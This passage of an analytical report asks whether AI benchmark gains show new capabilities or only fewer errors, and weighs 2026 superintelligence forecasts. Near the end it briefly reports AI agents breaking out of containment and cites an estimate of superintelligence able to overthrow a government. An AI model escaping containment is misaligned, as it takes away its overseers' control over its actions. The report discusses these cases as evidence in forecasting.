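Long tasks are a partial exception, because the length of task a model can complete keeps growing as long as its error rate per step keeps falling. But a lower error rate only helps if the model can already do every step.

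Even a real new capability supports a conclusion about superintelligence only if progress in one field carries over to most others. Calculators surpassed the best humans at numerical calculation long ago and kept improving, yet nobody considers them superintelligent. Ord notes in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that eminent mathematicians once spent something like half their working lives on such calculation, so it was not a minor skill.

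### What the chess result implies

Zhang and colleagues expected people to cite their chess models as evidence of a threat from superintelligence, and they argue against that reading. They write that removing noise "does not offer any evidence" that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, and that they have not shown that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. Their results fit this, since their best models reached a chess rating of about 1500, which many people also reach.

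The disclaimer covers one mechanism, not generative models in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover reasoning or combinations of skills.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, called the result an ordinary ensemble effect, in which a group's combined answer beats its members' separate ones, and thought "transcendence" was an absurd name for it. They also pointed out that the benefit disappeared when the model learned from stronger players. The benefit would have to continue for such models to offer a route to superintelligence, though the model's small size may also explain why it disappeared.

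In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell welcomes the paper for a different reason. He regards language models as a way of organising human knowledge, as libraries and markets are, and sees the chess model as an example because it extracts what a crowd of mediocre players collectively knows and discards their individual blunders. He suggests building on the work of Scott Page, who studies how groups with diverse perspectives can understand a problem better than experts who think alike. Farrell also criticises people who see a model beat humans at one task and conclude that it is starting to think and will soon improve itself.

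One reader replied that pooling knowledge gives people better access to the accepted view, which has often been wrong. This is the problem of shared bias again. Farrell also wondered whether noise reduction explains why language models seem to help weaker employees more than strong ones. The same reader doubted this explanation, because a person using a model as a tool is in a very different situation from a model trained on chess games.

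Farrell describes the paper's result as evidence against artificial general intelligence. This goes further than the paper, which says only that the result isn't evidence for novel solutions. The chess experiment would be evidence against new capabilities only if it had included a test likely to detect them.

### Whether learning from people sets a ceiling

A model that learns from human text doesn't have to stop at human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A model that has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict the rest, and for very large primes nobody knows a practical way to do this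 on an ordinary computer.

The same applies to less artificial text. Scientists get the numbers in a results section by running an experiment, but a model has to predict them from the earlier parts of the paper. Predicting people's mistakes can also take more knowledge than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Jiao and colleagues' chess network fits this description because its internal activity contained much of the knowledge missing from its imitations of weak players.

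This argument is about what training rewards, and a trained model may fall far short of the behavior it rewards. Commenters objected that the lowest possible prediction error is a poor guide to the error a particular system will reach. The reward for superhuman prediction may also be tiny. Suppose one token in a million comes from lists of factored numbers, and learning to factor would save 10 bits of prediction error on each. The average error would fall by only 0.00001 bits per token, so a model could probably gain much more by getting slightly better at ordinary prose.

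One commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument supports the more modest claim that human ability doesn't limit models trained on text. The commenter added that the question was already losing practical importance, because developers now also train models on rewards and on text that other models wrote. Yudkowsky's argument removes one objection to the third premise, but it isn't evidence that any model has surpassed the best humans. No benchmark score strengthens or weakens the argument.

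*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, another LessWrong post, does accept a ceiling, which it calls the wisdom of the crowd. In its example, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox in a competition that Francis Galton studied in 1906. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198. The post concludes that a language model can likewise write better text than the people it learned from, because it can leave out their random errors.

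That conclusion depends on how much of the error is random. One commenter thought bias could account for most human errors in reasoning, in which case the crowd would be little better than its members. Another doubted the post's claim that a text contains noise wherever it departs from the most likely next word, since some departures are creative. A reply conceded that consistency isn't always desirable and mentioned a venture capital firm that refused to invest in a company if all the firm's partners wanted to.

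In the same discussion, Yudkowsky proposed a harder test, in which a model trained only on scientific papers from before 2010 is asked to write the papers of 2020. Someone replied that a paper about a newly discovered bacterium reports facts that can't be deduced from earlier papers. A third commenter pointed out that Charles Darwin correctly inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. Better reasoning can therefore supply some of the missing facts, but the rest have to come from observing the world.

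### Fields where the evidence comes only from use

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this need for outside information will prevent AI from reaching superintelligence inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves against benchmarks to get higher scores without becoming much better at most real work.

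The argument starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. Reed cites a company called Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI models and says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. For most jobs, the training data contains descriptions of the work and advice about it, but no record of anyone doing it step by step. Someone could predict every word of a politician's biography and still not know how to win an election. Programming is an exception because code is text, so the training data contains the work itself.

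Reed considers two ways around this. Models could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. They could also practise in simulations, but the designers of a simulation have to know what success looks like. In business, success depends on how customers and competitors react, which nobody knows until the product is on sale. Reed therefore thinks most new abilities will come from deploying models throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

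Reed says that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, and cites this as evidence that the measures already mislead. If that proportion stayed the same, a rise in the score from 60% to 80% would mean a rise in usable solutions from about 30% to about 40%. If maintainers rejected all the additional solutions, usable ones would stay at about 30%.

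This objection applies to new capabilities as much as to noise reduction. A model might learn to solve programming problems that no earlier model could and still be no better at running a company. Recent results give Reed some support. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original, easier-to-check tasks, though people disagree about how to interpret the gap. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

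In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers that researchers can measure the ability to learn without testing every job. They can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also test whether a model trained only on text written before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods have often been useful well beyond the task they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it now also generates images.

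Reed anticipated this reply and doubts that researchers can tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether skill at learning artificial tasks carries over to learning real ones, and neither essay has direct evidence about that. Patel and Reed agree that current models are narrow. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will arrive more slowly and more visibly than many people expect.

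Even in mathematics, solving problems with checkable answers is only part of the work. Ord considers asking good questions and opening new fields more important than proof. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still need a way to choose which ones were worth proving, because the true statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. The basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry would have taken an afternoon to explain to Euclid, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord found very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this kind of work. He was writing in August 2026, before the largest results, but those also solved problems that people had posed.

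### Reliable experts at scale

A model that never does anything a good expert couldn't would still matter a great deal if it almost never slipped, worked around the clock and ran in as many copies as its owner could afford. For example, if radiologists misread 10% of scans, 7% through random slips and 3% through a shared misconception, a version of them without the random slips would misread only 3%.

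Whether such a model would count as superintelligence depends on the definition. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide, summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in a 2014 book.

| Form | What it means | Would reliable experts at scale qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does what a human mind can do, but much faster | Yes, if each copy works much faster than a person |
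| Collective | Many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many fields | Possibly, if the work divides well among them |
| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent | Not through reliability alone |

A human expert works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An AI copy of that expert that never stops and works at five times human speed would do as much as 21 experts, and 100,000 copies would do as much as 2.1 million. But a single project would not go 2.1 million times faster. If a tenth of the project has to happen in sequence, extra copies can make it at most ten times faster than one copy working alone, or 210 times faster than one expert.

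Low noise is especially important for the collective form, because the copies depend on each other's work and one error can spoil everything that follows. But it doesn't make the copies diverse. If the model has learned something false, all 100,000 copies share the mistake, whereas a large human organisation includes people who learned different things and can correct one another. Farrell's picture of pooled knowledge helps here only if the model can draw on such varied knowledge.

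Quality superintelligence would have to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. The standard can't be what people could do in principle, because a person with unlimited time and paper could follow the steps of any computer program by hand, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note. The line between speed and quality therefore depends on a time limit, just as pass@k depends on a limit on attempts. Among the 2026 results, the Navier–Stokes proof by about 10,000 agents looks more like collective superintelligence, and the Jacobian counterexample, which was unlikely to come from brute force, looks more like quality superintelligence. Both results are limited to mathematics.

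Noise reduction could also bring superintelligence closer by making models reliable experts, even though this wouldn't be evidence that models can already exceed people. If a company's models can run experiments and write code with few mistakes, its researchers can test more ideas and may find better methods sooner.

### How far a result should change someone's mind

The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a new series of models is gaining new capabilities over its predecessors ($N$), and an 80% chance that it is only becoming more consistent. After seeing a result $E$, Bayes' rule gives the new odds as

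$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(\text{not }N\mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)} \times \frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid \text{not }N)}.$$

The starting odds that the models have new capabilities are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A higher benchmark score is likely under both explanations, say 80% if the models have new capabilities and 70% if they are only more consistent. It raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.8/0.7, or 0.29, which is a probability of 22%. A rise in coverage over many attempts, with guesses ruled out, is much harder to get from consistency alone. If its probability is 60% with new capabilities and 5% with only more consistency, it raises the odds from 0.25 to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

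| Result | Probability with new capabilities | Probability with more consistency only | Belief in new capabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises | 80% | 70% | 22% |
| Score doesn't rise | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Coverage rises | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Coverage doesn't rise | 40% | 95% | 10% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for similar numbers. The last row describes the kind of finding that would support Farrell's stronger reading. A careful search that finds no new capabilities is evidence against them, although here it lowers the probability only from 20% to 10%.

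Many rising scores aren't much stronger evidence of new capabilities than one if they all have the same cause. If scores rose on ten benchmarks and each gain were independent evidence, confidence in new capabilities would go from 20% to 49%. But if a single improvement in consistency raised all ten scores, the other nine would add almost no evidence to the first.

The coverage result is weaker evidence if answers are short enough to guess or the older model gets too few attempts, because coverage could then often appear to rise without any new capability. Raising the probability of such a rise without new capability from 5% to 30% would cut the final belief in new capability from 75% to 33%.

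To draw a conclusion about superintelligence, the same person must also estimate how likely it is under each explanation. Suppose they give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if models are gaining new capabilities and a 5% chance if models are only becoming more consistent. Their overall estimate starts at 10%. The higher score raises it to 10.6%, and the higher coverage raises it to 24%. Someone who thinks, like Reed, that new capabilities in checkable fields carry over poorly to other fields would replace the 30% with a much lower number and raise their overall estimate less.

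### Why forecasters revised their views in 2026

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) cites results that no human had reached. Aaronson writes that in 2006, many sceptical computer scientists would have said to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson concludes that a technological singularity has already begun, though very unevenly.

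The Navier–Stokes solution is a new capability, so this argument doesn't depend on noise reduction. The escaped agents are evidence about control more than about ability. Using a test that people accepted twenty years ago avoids the temptation to dismiss every success afterwards, but an old test can still be a poor guide to general ability. A reader of Farrell's essay recalls that people also thought general AI was close when computers won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

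Patel (2026) revised a forecast for a similar reason. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* expects it by 2030. Patel attributes the progress in mathematics to persistence and to an ability to connect ideas from different fields. In this report's terms, persistence means many attempts and a verifier, and connecting ideas is skill generalization. Both can produce answers that no source gave.

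Patel accepts Ord's point that AI hasn't shown it can ask powerful questions, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. AI research may need that ability even less, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many such ideas remain undiscovered, a persistent search through combinations of known methods could find them.

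The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, relies more on benchmarks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

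Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Lifland and colleagues convert this to an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. (If the 80% applies to the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the result is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

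This estimate can't separate noise reduction from new capability, because it comes largely from scores on tasks with clear answers. It is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. And a doubling of pace means little unless each point on the scale represents the same gain in ability, which benchmark scores don't guarantee.

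However, this forecast depends less on the source of the gains than Aaronson's or Patel's does. More reliable models could speed up AI research even if they can't do anything new. But reliability alone may not be enough to replace human researchers. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extrapolates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This is closer to Ord's question-asking than to making fewer mistakes, and when models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

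Cotra's revision earlier in the year was based on time horizons. These mix several kinds of gain, so they aren't enough by themselves to identify the source either.

Forecasters with much the same evidence disagree widely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%.

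Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Better tests of today's models wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence, and gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.
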